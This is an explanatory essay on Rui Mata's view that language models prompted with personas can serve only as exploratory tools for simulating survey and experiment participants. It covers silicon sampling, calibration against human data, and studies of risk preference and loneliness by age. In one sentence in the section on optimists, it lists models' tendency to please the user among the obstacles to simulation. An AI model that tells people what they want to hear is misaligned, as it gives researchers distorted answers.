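# Rui Mata on large language models as simulated research participants

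## Who Rui Mata is and what a simulated participant is

Rui Mata is a psychologist at the University of Basel who studies how people make decisions. He and his colleague Dirk Wulff think researchers can use a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text to predict the next word or piece of a word, to explore how different groups of people might answer a survey or act in an experiment. In *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models*, Wulff and Mata (2026) call these simulations "exploratory tools" and not "substitutes for empirical engagement with real populations".

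### Mata's field

Mata heads the Center for Cognitive and Decision Sciences at the University of Basel. He comes from Lisbon, received his doctorate in Berlin in 2006, and joined Basel in 2014 after research posts in Lisbon, Michigan, Stanford and Berlin. These dates come from *The promise of Large Language Models for the psychological sciences*, an announcement by the Portuguese research center CIPsi of a lecture he gave there.

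Much of his work concerns risk preference, a person's tendency to take or avoid risks, and how it changes over a lifetime. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires or choice tasks. In a University of Basel profile, *Risk-taking from a psychological perspective*, Mata describes the usual tasks as artificial computer games in which people decide how much money to bet, and says he wants to predict real-world behavior instead. One joint project between Basel and Zurich relates investors' actual portfolios to psychological tests and brain imaging. In another, his team uses algorithms to search texts for features that predict how individuals see risk, for example how they react to natural disasters or stock market events.

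So Mata came to language models with an interest in what real people write and do. His text-analysis work uses computers to process words that people have produced, whereas in a simulation the computer produces the words and nobody needs to take part.

### How researchers make a simulated participant

A simulated participant is an LLM that a researcher has prompted to answer a survey or experiment as a person would. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe the common recipe. The researcher gives the model some background characteristics, such as age, gender and education, adds a description of the experimental condition, and asks how this type of person would respond. Telling the model whom to answer as is persona prompting. An invented example, with a question on risk:

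> You are a 68-year-old woman, a retired teacher living in Switzerland. You are taking part in a survey about everyday decisions. How willing are you, in general, to take risks? Answer with one whole number from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing).

The prompt contains the persona, the study text, and then the question with the permitted answers. For an experiment, the study text would be longer, and the researcher would write a version for each condition.

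Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The researcher can take the most probable token every time or let the program draw one at random according to the probabilities. In *A tutorial on open-source large language models for behavioral science*, which Mata co-wrote, Hussain, Binz and colleagues (2024) use the most probable token in their example and note that random draws make the output more varied but somewhat less coherent and reproducible.

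Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives the answer "4" a probability of 0.5, "5" a probability of 0.3 and "3" a probability of 0.2. If the researcher always takes the most probable token, a thousand runs all return 4. With random draws, the thousand answers average about 4.1, with a standard deviation of 0.7. These draws all come from one distribution, so more runs estimate the model's average for this one persona more precisely, but they don't add people to the sample as interviewing another thousand retired teachers would.

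To mimic a population, the researcher has to vary the persona, for instance by writing prompts whose ages, genders and countries match census proportions. The program then extracts the number from each reply, and the researcher pools the numbers and analyzes them as if they came from respondents. The wider literature calls the pooled set a silicon sample, whereas Wulff and Mata write of "persona-based steering" and of simulations "in silico", meaning on a computer.

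The choice of model also shapes the answers. After a model has learned to predict text, most developers post-train it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. In one common method, people write example answers for the model to imitate. In another, people choose which of two outputs they prefer, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then use its predictions to train the first. Hussain and colleagues recommend the resulting chat models for simulating participants because their output is often more coherent and human-like. The retired teacher's answer therefore comes from a model trained to be a good assistant, which is not obviously the same as a model trained to be a typical respondent.

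### The model itself, a persona or a digital twin

Without a persona in the prompt, the same question on risk is about the model itself. In an example from the tutorial, Hussain and colleagues gave a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 the cognitive reflection test, a set of three short puzzles that each invite a quick wrong answer. The prompt described a psychological study and gave the instructions for participants, but did not say who the participant was. The model solved two of the three puzzles, while people solve between one and two on average.

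Researchers have done the same with personality questionnaires. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, which Mata did not co-author, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 LLMs a 300-item inventory, presenting each item in a fresh context and in the wording that people had seen. In *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, Ong (2024) distinguishes this kind of research, which he calls GPT-ology, from silicon sampling. The two are easy to confuse because they can use the same questionnaire and scoring, but a risk score of 4 from a model without a persona is not yet evidence about any group of people.

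With a demographic persona, a researcher makes a claim about a group and tests it by comparing the model's answers with those of real members of that group. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, a methodological guide, offers ways to base personas on psychology as well as demographic categories. But however much detail the researcher adds about the retired teacher, she still represents a type of person, so there is no individual who can be asked whether the 4 was right.

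A digital twin simulates a specific real person. The prompt contains that person's earlier survey answers, interview transcripts or other personal information, and the model predicts how they would answer something new. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Park and colleagues built twins from long interviews with 1,000 people and compared each twin's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, with the person's own. Because people don't always give the same answers twice, Park and colleagues had them repeat the survey two weeks later and divided each twin's accuracy by the share of answers the person repeated. The result was 85%. For example, if someone gave the same answer to 80% of the questions both times, a twin with that score would match the person's answers on 68% of the questions.

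That figure measures success relative to human consistency, though it is easy to misread as 85% of answers correct. Building a twin requires interviewing the person first, so twins can extend a human sample but cannot replace one. A demographic persona takes a minute to write, which is much of its appeal and also why its accuracy needs external checking.

### The texts behind his position

Mata's main co-authors on LLMs are Wulff, who works at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin and at Basel, and Zak Hussain, a researcher at Mata's center. The tutorial, by Hussain, Marcel Binz, Mata and Wulff, came out in *Behavior Research Methods* in 2024. It teaches behavioral researchers, with code, how to turn text into numbers for analysis, train a model further on a particular task, and have a model respond as a participant would. In September 2024 Wulff, Hussain and Mata posted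 a preprint titled *The behavioral and social sciences need open LLMs*. The three also planned a workshop on the subject at Basel for February 2025, with a day of training and a day of research talks.

In their next joint paper, *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) object to dismissing LLMs as "just" next-token predictors. It was published in the *Findings* of ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

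The review that Wulff and Mata wrote without other coauthors bears most directly on simulated participants. They posted it on 31 October 2025 as *Advancing Cognitive Science with LLMs*, and the third version, dated 29 May 2026, has its present title. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) cites it as a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Most of the review is about using LLMs to map scattered literatures, turn verbal theories into formal ones, and find questionnaires that measure the same trait under different names. Wulff and Mata are clearly enthusiastic about several of these uses and have done empirical work on the questionnaires. They discuss simulated groups in one paragraph, followed by some cautions. They report no simulation experiment of their own there, so their position is a judgment about other people's research and depends on how sound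 that research is.

Mata has also spoken about LLMs without co-authors. The Portuguese lecture took place on Monday 11 September, a date that matches the 2023 calendar. Its abstract covers using LLMs to clarify how psychological concepts and measures relate and to predict human attitudes and behavior, as well as the models' limitations. It does not mention simulated participants, so his position on them has to be inferred from the joint papers.

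### The case for open models

The tutorial's introduction calls open-source frameworks "indispensable" for using LLMs in behavioral science. This claim is easier to attribute to Mata himself because the list of contributions credits him with the introduction's original draft. Models can be open to different degrees. With a closed model, researchers send prompts to a company's servers and get text back. With an open-weight model, they can download the weights, the numbers that the network learned in training, but often can't find out much about the training itself. A fully open model also lets them inspect the training sources.

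The simplest of the arguments is that a researcher who downloads a model can keep that exact version for good. Hussain and colleagues noted that OpenAI's interface did not then guarantee access to the same version after updates. If the simulated retired teacher answers 4 this year and 6 next year, a researcher using a closed model may be unable to tell whether the company changed the model or something was wrong with the first study.

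Reproducing a silicon sample takes a little more than a saved model. Where answers involve random draws, the researcher can also fix the seed, a number that determines the sequence of draws. Another laboratory with the same model, prompts, settings and seed should then be able to regenerate the sample, in principle answer by answer, which is impossible in a study with human participants. This is reproducibility only in a narrow sense, because if the original estimate of what retired teachers think was wrong, the second laboratory would reproduce the error.

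Inspecting the training data helps with a different problem. When a model reproduces a well-known finding, the published study may have been in its training data. Hussain and colleagues raise this about their own example, since the cognitive reflection test and its answers may have been in Llama 2's training text. With a fully open model, a researcher could search that text to find out. Meta released Llama 2's weights but not its training data, so researchers can save a fixed version of the model but can't search the text it was trained on. Anyone who cites this argument for open models should check whether their model's training data is available or only its weights.

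Running a model on the researcher's own computer also helps protect privacy, because sensitive material stays there. This would matter a good deal for a digital twin built from someone's interview transcripts. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview *How artificial intelligence is transforming psychology*, Wulff adds that open models would let scientists train versions specifically for research.

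The drawbacks of open models are hardware costs and possibly lower quality. Hussain and colleagues put the memory needed for the largest Llama 2 at up to 300 gigabytes, although a smaller version, stored at lower numerical precision, ran in about 16. The evidence on quality is mixed. In the tutorial, an open model predicted how people's answers to different personality items correlate about as well as the best paid services did (r = .39 for single items), but this tested how well models process questionnaires, not how well they answer them. When Meyer and colleagues had models answer questionnaires, the ten proprietary models showed less response bias, a tendency to favor one end of the scale whatever the item asks, than the 46 open ones. The difference was statistically clear on two of the five traits. A psychologist who picks an open model for good scientific reasons may therefore get somewhat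 worse answers.

Other researchers have reached conclusions similar to those of Mata and his co-authors. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, want psychologists to prioritize open models and standardize their reporting of LLM use. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, judge closed models generally unsuited to scientific inference, with some exceptions. Wulff and Mata now ask for less than the word "indispensable" suggests. They note that much behavioral research still relies on closed models and propose that researchers be required to justify their choice of model.

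## What simulations promise and why Mata limits them to exploration

Wulff and Mata consider simulated participants because most of psychology's data come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and many findings don't hold elsewhere. They think language models can help with this problem. Researchers can use them to extract details of people's circumstances from real text, as one team did with more than 100,000 everyday dilemmas from online forums, or to simulate how people from different groups would respond.

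Mata and coauthors write that simulated groups may offer "a provisional means of exploring" whether a theory or intervention carries over to other contexts when collecting data directly is difficult or infeasible. Simulations can't replace studying the people themselves, but they can make assumptions visible and show where researchers most need more data. A table in the review makes a slightly stronger claim, listing "in-silico testing of interventions across diverse populations" among the things that models make possible. The same row lists ethical judgment, grounding in context, checking each subgroup and deciding which variability matters to the theory as tasks for humans.

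A simulation might expose a hidden assumption, as in this invented example. Suppose a letter listing prices persuades students in Basel to switch to a cheaper phone plan. Before seeking funding to repeat the study with older people in rural Portugal, a psychologist simulates it, and the effect vanishes whenever the persona has no internet connection. The psychologist now sees that the theory depends on people being able to switch online, and knows to ask about internet access in the real study. The simulated result is not itself a finding about rural Portugal.

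### The argument in premises

Wulff and Mata don't set out their reasoning formally. As premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

1. Psychologists know too little about many populations, and data on some of them are hard to collect.
2. A model prompted with personas can reflect some real differences between groups.
3. Its answers can also be wrong about a group, because the training text overrepresents some populations and because answers shift with the model version and the prompt.
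4. Only data from the group itself can show whether the answers are wrong.
5. Therefore researchers can use simulations to decide what to study, but still have to study the people.

Wulff and Mata never quite state the premise that researchers need data from the group itself, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. They do ask researchers to validate outputs rigorously across cultural and demographic contexts.

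Critics who think personas yield only stereotypes deny that the answers reflect real differences. Optimists accept that the answers are often wrong today but expect better methods to fix this. Researchers who test a model on some studies and then trust it on similar ones reject the need for data from each new group.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) directly supports the claim about shifting answers. It compares silicon samples that differ in the model, the randomness or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail and the method of sampling questionnaire scales. Even these few choices changed how well the simulated answers matched human data. A researcher without human data for comparison has no good way to choose among the settings, and may settle on the ones that give the expected result.

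### Silicon voters and *Homo silicus*

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) ran an early large test of whether personas capture real group differences. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and introduced the term "silicon sampling". For each respondent to a long-running American election survey, they wrote a first-person backstory with details such as race, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They then recorded how likely the model was to complete "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name.

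The method corrects for the fact that people who write online are not a cross-section of voters. The model supplies the probability of a vote given a background, and the survey supplies the mix of backgrounds:

> P(vote) = sum over all backgrounds of P(vote | background) × P

The result is right only if the model gets the first part right. GPT-3 put Donald Trump's vote at 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7% among the respondents, and at 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. Estimates with errors that large would be useless for calling a close election. For individual respondents, the simulated vote matched the reported one in 85% to 89% of cases, depending on the year. The match was 97% for strong partisans and only 53% for pure independents in 2020, barely better than a coin toss. Since the backstories included party and ideology, much of this accuracy requires little more than predicting that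 people vote for their own party.

In a harder test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions and had it predict the twelfth. They then measured how strongly the answers were associated in the simulated and human data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference was 0.026, which is small, although overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in such an average.

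Argyle and colleagues call this kind of match algorithmic fidelity, how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. They recommend using silicon samples to try out question wordings and plan analyses once researchers have established this fidelity for a given model and topic. They also write that models can be used "prior to or in the absence of human data". Wulff and Mata's position allows both, but anything researchers learn without human data remains provisional.

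Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) reach a similar view in their economics paper, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They call a prompted model *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the idealized rational agent of economic theory. In one experiment they reused a survey question from 1986, in which a shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% of the people surveyed had called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 six political identities, from socialist to libertarian, and four new prices, from $16 to $100, and collected 100 answers for each combination.

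The personas generally judged larger increases more harshly, and right-leaning personas objected less. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were identical, which would be unlikely in any group of 100 people. The 1986 report gave little information about its respondents, so nobody can check the political pattern against it. The pattern is therefore a hypothesis that a new survey could test cheaply.

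Horton and colleagues consider this work closer to economic theory than to data collection and expect its results to need empirical confirmation. They disclose a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the documentation for their simulation software, so their caution goes against their interest.

### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), published in *Nature*, provides much better evidence that simulations contain useful information. A team led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychology researcher at Harvard, assembled 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, all with plans that the original researchers had registered in advance. Together the experiments had 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The team had GPT-4 simulate how representative Americans would respond to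 the material in each condition, then compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict each effect.

The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects. Exposure to the results in training can't explain most of this success, because the correlations stayed high for studies not yet published or posted at the model's training cutoff.

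GPT-4 was much worse at judging how large the effects were. In a commentary on the study, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology puts GPT-4's estimates at around twice the real size. A psychologist who planned a study around such estimates would recruit too few people. Suppose a simulation predicts a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups and the true difference is 0.2. An 80% chance of detecting the predicted difference requires about 100 people per group, but the same chance of detecting the true one requires about 400. With only 100 per group, the chance of detecting the true difference falls below 30%. Halving every prediction would help only if the exaggeration were the same on every topic.

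Simulations can also produce effects where people show none. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which Cui and colleagues reproduced up to 81% of the main effects with LLMs. But depending on the model, they also got significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Because simulations produce significant results this often, they are better for ranking promising ideas than for deciding whether any of them works.

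Ranking is still valuable. In a second archive, with 606 effects from 15 megastudies (studies that test many interventions at once), Ashokkumar and colleagues found correlations that were lower but comparable to those of pooled experts. According to Bickley, combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone. That is a good argument for using a simulation to help choose which of ten messages to test.

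The 70 experiments come from the United States, whose population is probably the best documented in the world, and even there accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples. Wulff and Mata most want to use simulations for groups on which data are scarce. The study firmly supports their premise that personas can carry real information, but it provides much less evidence about those groups.

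### The optimists' reply

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, think researchers can already use simulations, cautiously, for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. Wulff and Mata agree with them about this, but not with their expectation that simulations will in time support complete studies, including ones that are impossible with people, such as a trial of a sweeping government policy.

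They list several obstacles, including outputs that lack human variety, errors about particular groups and a tendency to please the user. They also worry that a model may match people by unhumanlike means and fail in unfamiliar settings. They think all of these problems can be addressed and propose remedies. For example, a researcher can replace a demographic label with a long interview, or ask the model to forecast other people's answers as an expert would instead of playing a respondent.

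The trend across models gives them some support. On the archive in the 2024 working paper, they report adjusted correlations with the real effects of −0.09 and 0.25 for two versions of GPT-3, 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Laypeople scored 0.84. (Anthis and colleagues describe the GPT-4 figure as 91% of the variation, but a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83%.) GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a case against substitution that rests on current error rates will probably weaken.

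But Anthis and colleagues point out that Hewitt and colleagues did not report how well the model did on results that people found hard to predict. Scientists would learn most from those results, and a simulation that succeeds only where laypeople also succeed saves time but adds little knowledge. Anthis and colleagues therefore want researchers to publicly register simulated predictions, alongside expert forecasts, before collecting the human data. They too rely on human data to establish trust, but once a model has passed this test in one domain, they would use it more freely there.

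Some critics would object to simulated participants however accurate they were. Anthis and colleagues cite a review by Agnew and colleagues, who conclude that proposals to simulate participants conflict with the foundational values of research with people. Wulff and Mata's stated reasons mostly concern error and the need for validation, so a far more accurate model would weaken their case more than that of Agnew and colleagues.

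### Why resemblance is not enough

Hullman and colleagues examine how researchers justify treating simulated and human answers as interchangeable. In an approach they call heuristic validation, a researcher shows that a model reproduces some human results, then uses it on related questions without human data. The evidence might be that effects point in the same direction, that effect sizes correlate, or that readers can't tell the two sets of answers apart. Wulff and Mata require data from each new group, which would be unnecessary if heuristic validation were enough.

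Hullman and colleagues reject it for confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, they give two conditions for simply replacing human participants with a model. The model must not have trained on the study materials, or its success on them will exaggerate how well it does on other materials. Its errors must also not change the averages the researcher uses to calculate the result.

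Small errors can violate the condition about averages. Suppose a model makes young people half a point too willing to take risks on a 0-to-10 scale and old people half a point too cautious. With equal numbers of both, the overall average is exactly right, but the gap between young and old is a full point too large. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues with simulated labels that were 90% accurate. Using these labels in a regression biased the estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

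A researcher can rule out such errors only by knowing how people in each group answer, which is what the simulation was supposed to reveal. This strongly supports the premise that only data from the group can settle the matter.

Wulff and Mata prefer an approach close to what Hullman and colleagues call simulate-then-validate, in which a researcher screens many designs with a model and tests the promising ones on people. This is safer because the final test uses people, but the screening can still mislead. Many effects in social science are small, so a small bias in the model can mask a real effect or produce a false one. In one set of simulations by Manning and colleagues, the model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both failures were among the smaller effects. Later tests on people can catch false positives, but if the model wrongly shows no effect, the researcher may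 drop the idea and never discover the error.

Hullman also suggests a use for simulations that does not require accurate forecasts. In a blog post, *Validating language models as study participants*, she proposes asking a model for plausible but awkward data, so that researchers notice the assumptions in their study design. This is perhaps the clearest example of how simulations could make assumptions visible, as Wulff and Mata hope.

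### Calibrating with human answers

In statistical calibration, the researcher measures the model's error on some real people and subtracts it. For a mean, the simplest estimator that Hullman and colleagues describe is:

> calibrated mean = average of all simulated answers + average of (human answer − simulated answer) in the human sample

Willingness to take risks can again serve as an example, with invented numbers. A researcher writes 10,000 personas that match the country's older population, and their simulated answers average 4.6. The researcher also recruits 200 older people at random, whose answers average 3.9. When the model simulates these 200 people from their background details, its answers average 4.5, which is 0.6 too high. The calibrated mean is 4.6 − 0.6 = 4.0.

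The estimate of 4.0 is slightly above the human average of 3.9 because the model predicts less risk-taking for these 200 people (4.5) than for the older population (4.6). Under this method, that difference counts as evidence that the sample happened to be somewhat cautious. If every prediction were 2 points higher, the correction would be 2 points larger and the estimate would still be 4.0.

Calibration can also reduce uncertainty. If human answers have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 200 people has a standard error of about 0.14. If the differences between human and simulated answers have a standard deviation of 1.6, the calibrated mean has a standard error of about 0.11, about the same as surveying 300 people without the model. If the predictions are worse and the differences have a standard deviation of 2.3, the standard error rises to 0.16, and the researcher would have done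 better to ignore the model. A method called prediction-powered inference avoids this by shrinking the weight on the simulated answers toward zero when they are uninformative.

With the best weight and a very large simulated sample, n real participants are equivalent to n / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between individuals' real and simulated answers. A correlation of 0.35 adds only about 14%. Gains in practice have been similarly small. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones and got the equivalent of at most 11,275 human decisions. In two large surveys, Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14%.

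This is consistent with the correlation of 0.85 for experimental effects, because that correlation compares averages over many people, whose individual quirks largely cancel out, while calibration for a mean depends on predicting each person. People are also inconsistent, which limits how well any method can predict them. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human data to estimate the model's error would be just as happy using those data alone. Many researchers probably would be if the gain from adding the model were 14%.

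### Calibration and Mata's line

Wulff and Mata don't mention calibration in their paragraph on simulated groups, but it seems to fit their ban on substitutes, because the researcher still has to engage with the real population and human answers determine where the estimate is centered. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) describe it in similar terms in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, where they use predictions in randomized experiments "not as substitutes for human data, but as auxiliary measurements".

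It fits the phrase "exploratory tools" less well, because a calibrated estimate can be used in a confirmatory test. Wulff and Mata's contrast between exploring and substituting leaves out this use. Calibration also allows a little substitution. If simulated answers make a sample of 200 people as informative as one of 228, a researcher who had planned to recruit 228 can recruit 28 fewer. This substitution is limited, though, and the researcher still needs the other 200 people's answers to measure how much the simulated ones add.

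Other proposals come closer to the limit Mata sets. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends calibrating a model on human data, testing whether its estimates are equivalent to people's, and then using it to estimate many averages. It still uses human data for calibration and validation, and it excludes simulating individuals. But each later estimate depends on the earlier test still applying, and validating the model in every subgroup, as Wulff and Mata demand, would require new human data whenever the population changes.

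Calibration can't help where data collection is infeasible, because the correction has to come from members of the group. A psychologist could borrow the correction from another group, but only by assuming that the model errs in the same way about both. For example, if the 0.6-point correction came from students in Basel, subtracting it from the answers of simulated pensioners in rural Portugal would make the result look more rigorous without making it more credible.

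## Representativeness, variance and differences between age groups

Suppose people in their thirties average 5 on a 0-to-10 question about willingness to take risks, people in their seventies average 4, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 2.5. A simulation of this survey can go wrong in three ways. It can return averages of 6 and 5, which are too high although the gap is right. It can return the correct averages but place almost everyone too close to their group's average. Or it can return an average of 4.5 for both groups, which removes the age difference even though the overall average is correct if the groups are the same size.

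A representative sample has to match the population being studied in its averages, its spread and the differences between groups, and a match on one of these is weak evidence of a match on the others.

### Why Wulff and Mata expect errors

Wulff and Mata worry that the training text overrepresents dominant languages and cultures. Psychology's mostly Western samples make the resulting errors harder to notice. If a model has learned mostly from Western text and is checked against results from mostly Western participants, a good match is little evidence that it can simulate anyone else.

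Wulff and Mata recommend diversifying the data used for training and evaluation, documenting where those data come from, auditing models for bias, and validating outputs in each demographic subgroup. In a study of risk and age, subgroup validation means comparing simulated 70-year-olds with real ones, because pooling the age groups could hide opposite errors in young and old. Mata's field has unusually good data for this comparison.

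### How risk preference changes with age in people

*Life-Course Trajectories of Risk-Taking Propensity* (Liu, Bagaïni and colleagues, 2023), with Mata as the senior member of the team, is the largest source. It combines data on 187,733 people in 19 countries from long-running surveys that measured risk-taking at least three times. Self-reported willingness to take risks was lower at older ages, both in general and in specific areas such as money, driving and health. Women reported less risk-taking than men at all ages, with little sign that the gap changed with age. The size of the age effect differed considerably between areas of life and between samples.

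An earlier poster by Liu, Bagaïni and colleagues, *Age differences in risk-taking propensity*, used 10 panels with 168,925 respondents. In a typical sample, about 41% of the variation in answers came from stable differences between people, and the rest came from changes in the same person's answers between survey waves. In *Risk Preferences and Age*, Bagaïni and Mata show German answers to a 0-to-10 question much like the one above. They stress how widely individuals differ around the average lines for men and women; some people remain willing to take risks well into old age.

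The decline also depends on how researchers measure risk preference. *Convergence of Age Differences in Risk Preference, Impulsivity, and Self-Control* (Tisdall, Frey and colleagues, 2024), which Wulff and Mata co-wrote, tested 148 people aged 16 to 81 with many kinds of measure. Older people described themselves as less inclined to take risks, and people who knew them agreed. But age effects were mostly absent in behavioral tasks, hormones and brain imaging. *Measuring Risk Preference* (2023), a dissertation by Bagaïni that Mata supervised, also reports that self-reported risk preference declines with age, while published results from behavioral tasks don't show the decline that most theories predict.

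These are all studies of people, and Mata and his coauthors don't propose in them that the findings be used as a standard for simulated participants. That use is an inference. By that standard, older personas should report less willingness to take risks, but every age group should include both bold and cautious personas, and the age difference should shrink or vanish on many behavioral tasks, so a model that made every older persona cautious on every measure would fail.

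### Risk and gender in simulated investors

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested two small open models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, on 400 personas aged 20 to 60. When asked for each persona's attitude to risk as an investor, Llama classified 54% of the youngest group and 72% of the oldest as risk-averse, and OLMo classified 49% and 65%. Older personas also put less of a $10 stake into shares. The researchers think these results agree well with earlier findings on people, some of them Mata's.

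Llama labeled 94.5% of the female personas risk-averse, compared with 24.5% of the male ones, and OLMo was about as extreme. The direction of this difference is right, but real men and women vary so widely among themselves that it is hard to believe nearly all women belong in one category. The study has no matching human sample, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown. Another model wrote the personas, including their jobs and hobbies, and may have introduced some of the stereotypes.

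In a harder task, the models chose between gambles and guaranteed amounts of money. The researchers then fitted prospect theory, a standard account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, to these choices. This time they found no significant differences by age or gender, and concluded that the models had failed to take the personas into account.

If age effects are mostly absent when people do behavioral tasks, as the work by Tisdall and colleagues suggests, a flat line across ages may be closer to the truth than the slope the researchers expected. But a model whose answers don't depend on the persona would also produce a flat line, so this is not much of a success. The averages look wrong too. In prospect theory, the parameter for how heavily losses count relative to gains is above 1 for people who dislike losses more than they like equal gains, but it was about 0.5 for Llama.

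### Loneliness in four countries

*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compares simulated age groups directly with real ones. It uses a European survey that scored loneliness from 3 to 9 using three questions. In France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, adults aged 18 to 34 were lonelier than those aged 65 or older, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. The researchers then asked Mistral Small 4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra to answer as a member of each age group in each country.

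Mistral simulated older people as the lonelier group in France, Italy and Poland, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in Italy and Poland. The error was mostly in the older group. Older Poles averaged 4.27 in the survey and 6.27 in Mistral's simulation. These results fit the stereotype that older people are lonely, but the design can't show that a stereotype caused them. Mistral's estimates of the group averages were less accurate in all four countries when the prompt stated the age than when it didn't.

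DeepSeek got the direction of the age gap right everywhere. In France its gap was 0.93 points, close to the real 1.00, but both of its group averages were about 0.7 points too low, and these errors canceled in the subtraction. The simulation would therefore have passed a check of the age gap alone, even though its estimates of how lonely French people are were badly misleading. DeepSeek's figures for older adults are also less certain, because about 15% of its answers under one wording were unusable.

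Li and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the distribution of scores in each age group without role-playing respondents. This gave a more accurate age gap in every country for Mistral and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra's estimate for France was 0.95 points, compared with 0.23 when it played respondents. So the model could produce nearly the right answer when asked for a statistic, and much of the error came from the role-play. This counts against persona prompting, which appeals to researchers because it gives them something resembling respondents.

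### Lotteries in four cities

The opposite pattern, bad averages with a plausible ranking of groups, appears in a comparison across cultures. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, had data from 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing who had chosen between lotteries. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and had them make the same choices. From the choices they estimated a number r, using a function that gives an amount of money x this value:

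> U(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

A person with r = 0 cares only about the average payoff, and a higher r means more caution. These are the average estimates with English prompts:

| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

One of the Sydney lotteries offered equal chances of winning 20 or 0.50, worth 10.25 on average. A person with a risk-aversion coefficient (r) of 0.420 would accept as little as a guaranteed 7.33 instead, while the person simulated by GPT-4o, with r = 1.387, would accept as little as 1.72. Song and colleagues conclude that both models are generally more risk-averse than people, but o1-mini was less risk-averse than the real participants in Hong Kong, by far the largest sample.

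GPT-4o is less accurate than o1-mini in every city, but it ranks the four cities in the same order as the human data. o1-mini puts Dhaka first instead of third. Both rankings are weak evidence because the lotteries weren't the same in every city and the Dhaka sample consisted of taxi drivers.

Most of the original participants in Hong Kong and Nanjing had answered in Chinese, so Song and colleagues repeated those simulations with Chinese prompts, but the match got worse. GPT-4o's estimate for Nanjing rose from 0.357 to 0.951, when the true figure was 0.130. Song and colleagues suspect the cause is that the training text was mostly English. That would support Wulff and Mata's concern about dominant languages, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

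### Respondents who are too alike and too accurate

In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), Garzón, Baron and colleagues simulated respondents from France, Germany and Spain in SHARE, a large European survey of people aged 50 and over. According to the companion website for the age analysis that Mata co-wrote, SHARE also supplied many of that analysis's national samples. Garzón and colleagues gave a demographic agent seven facts about a person, such as age, income and marital status. A survey-anchored agent also received the same person's answers to about 175 other questions. They ran the main model, Qwen3-14B, locally because SHARE's privacy rules don't allow sending the data to a cloud service.

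The mismatch is the share of answers that would have to move to a different option for the simulated and human distributions to agree. Across 15 questions and 5,461 people, it averaged 42% for demographic agents and 28% for survey-anchored ones. The demographic agents' answers tended to cluster in the middle. When asked how likely they were to be working full-time after 63, real people gave mostly very low or very high answers, while the demographic agents gave moderate ones.

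The agents were also too good at arithmetic. One question asks how much €2,000 will grow to in two years at 10% interest. Nearly every demographic agent gave the correct answer, €2,420, whereas many real respondents got it wrong or said they didn't know. The survey-anchored agents made a few of the usual mistakes, such as forgetting the interest on the interest, but far fewer than real respondents did. This simulated population would therefore be almost useless for studying financial literacy.

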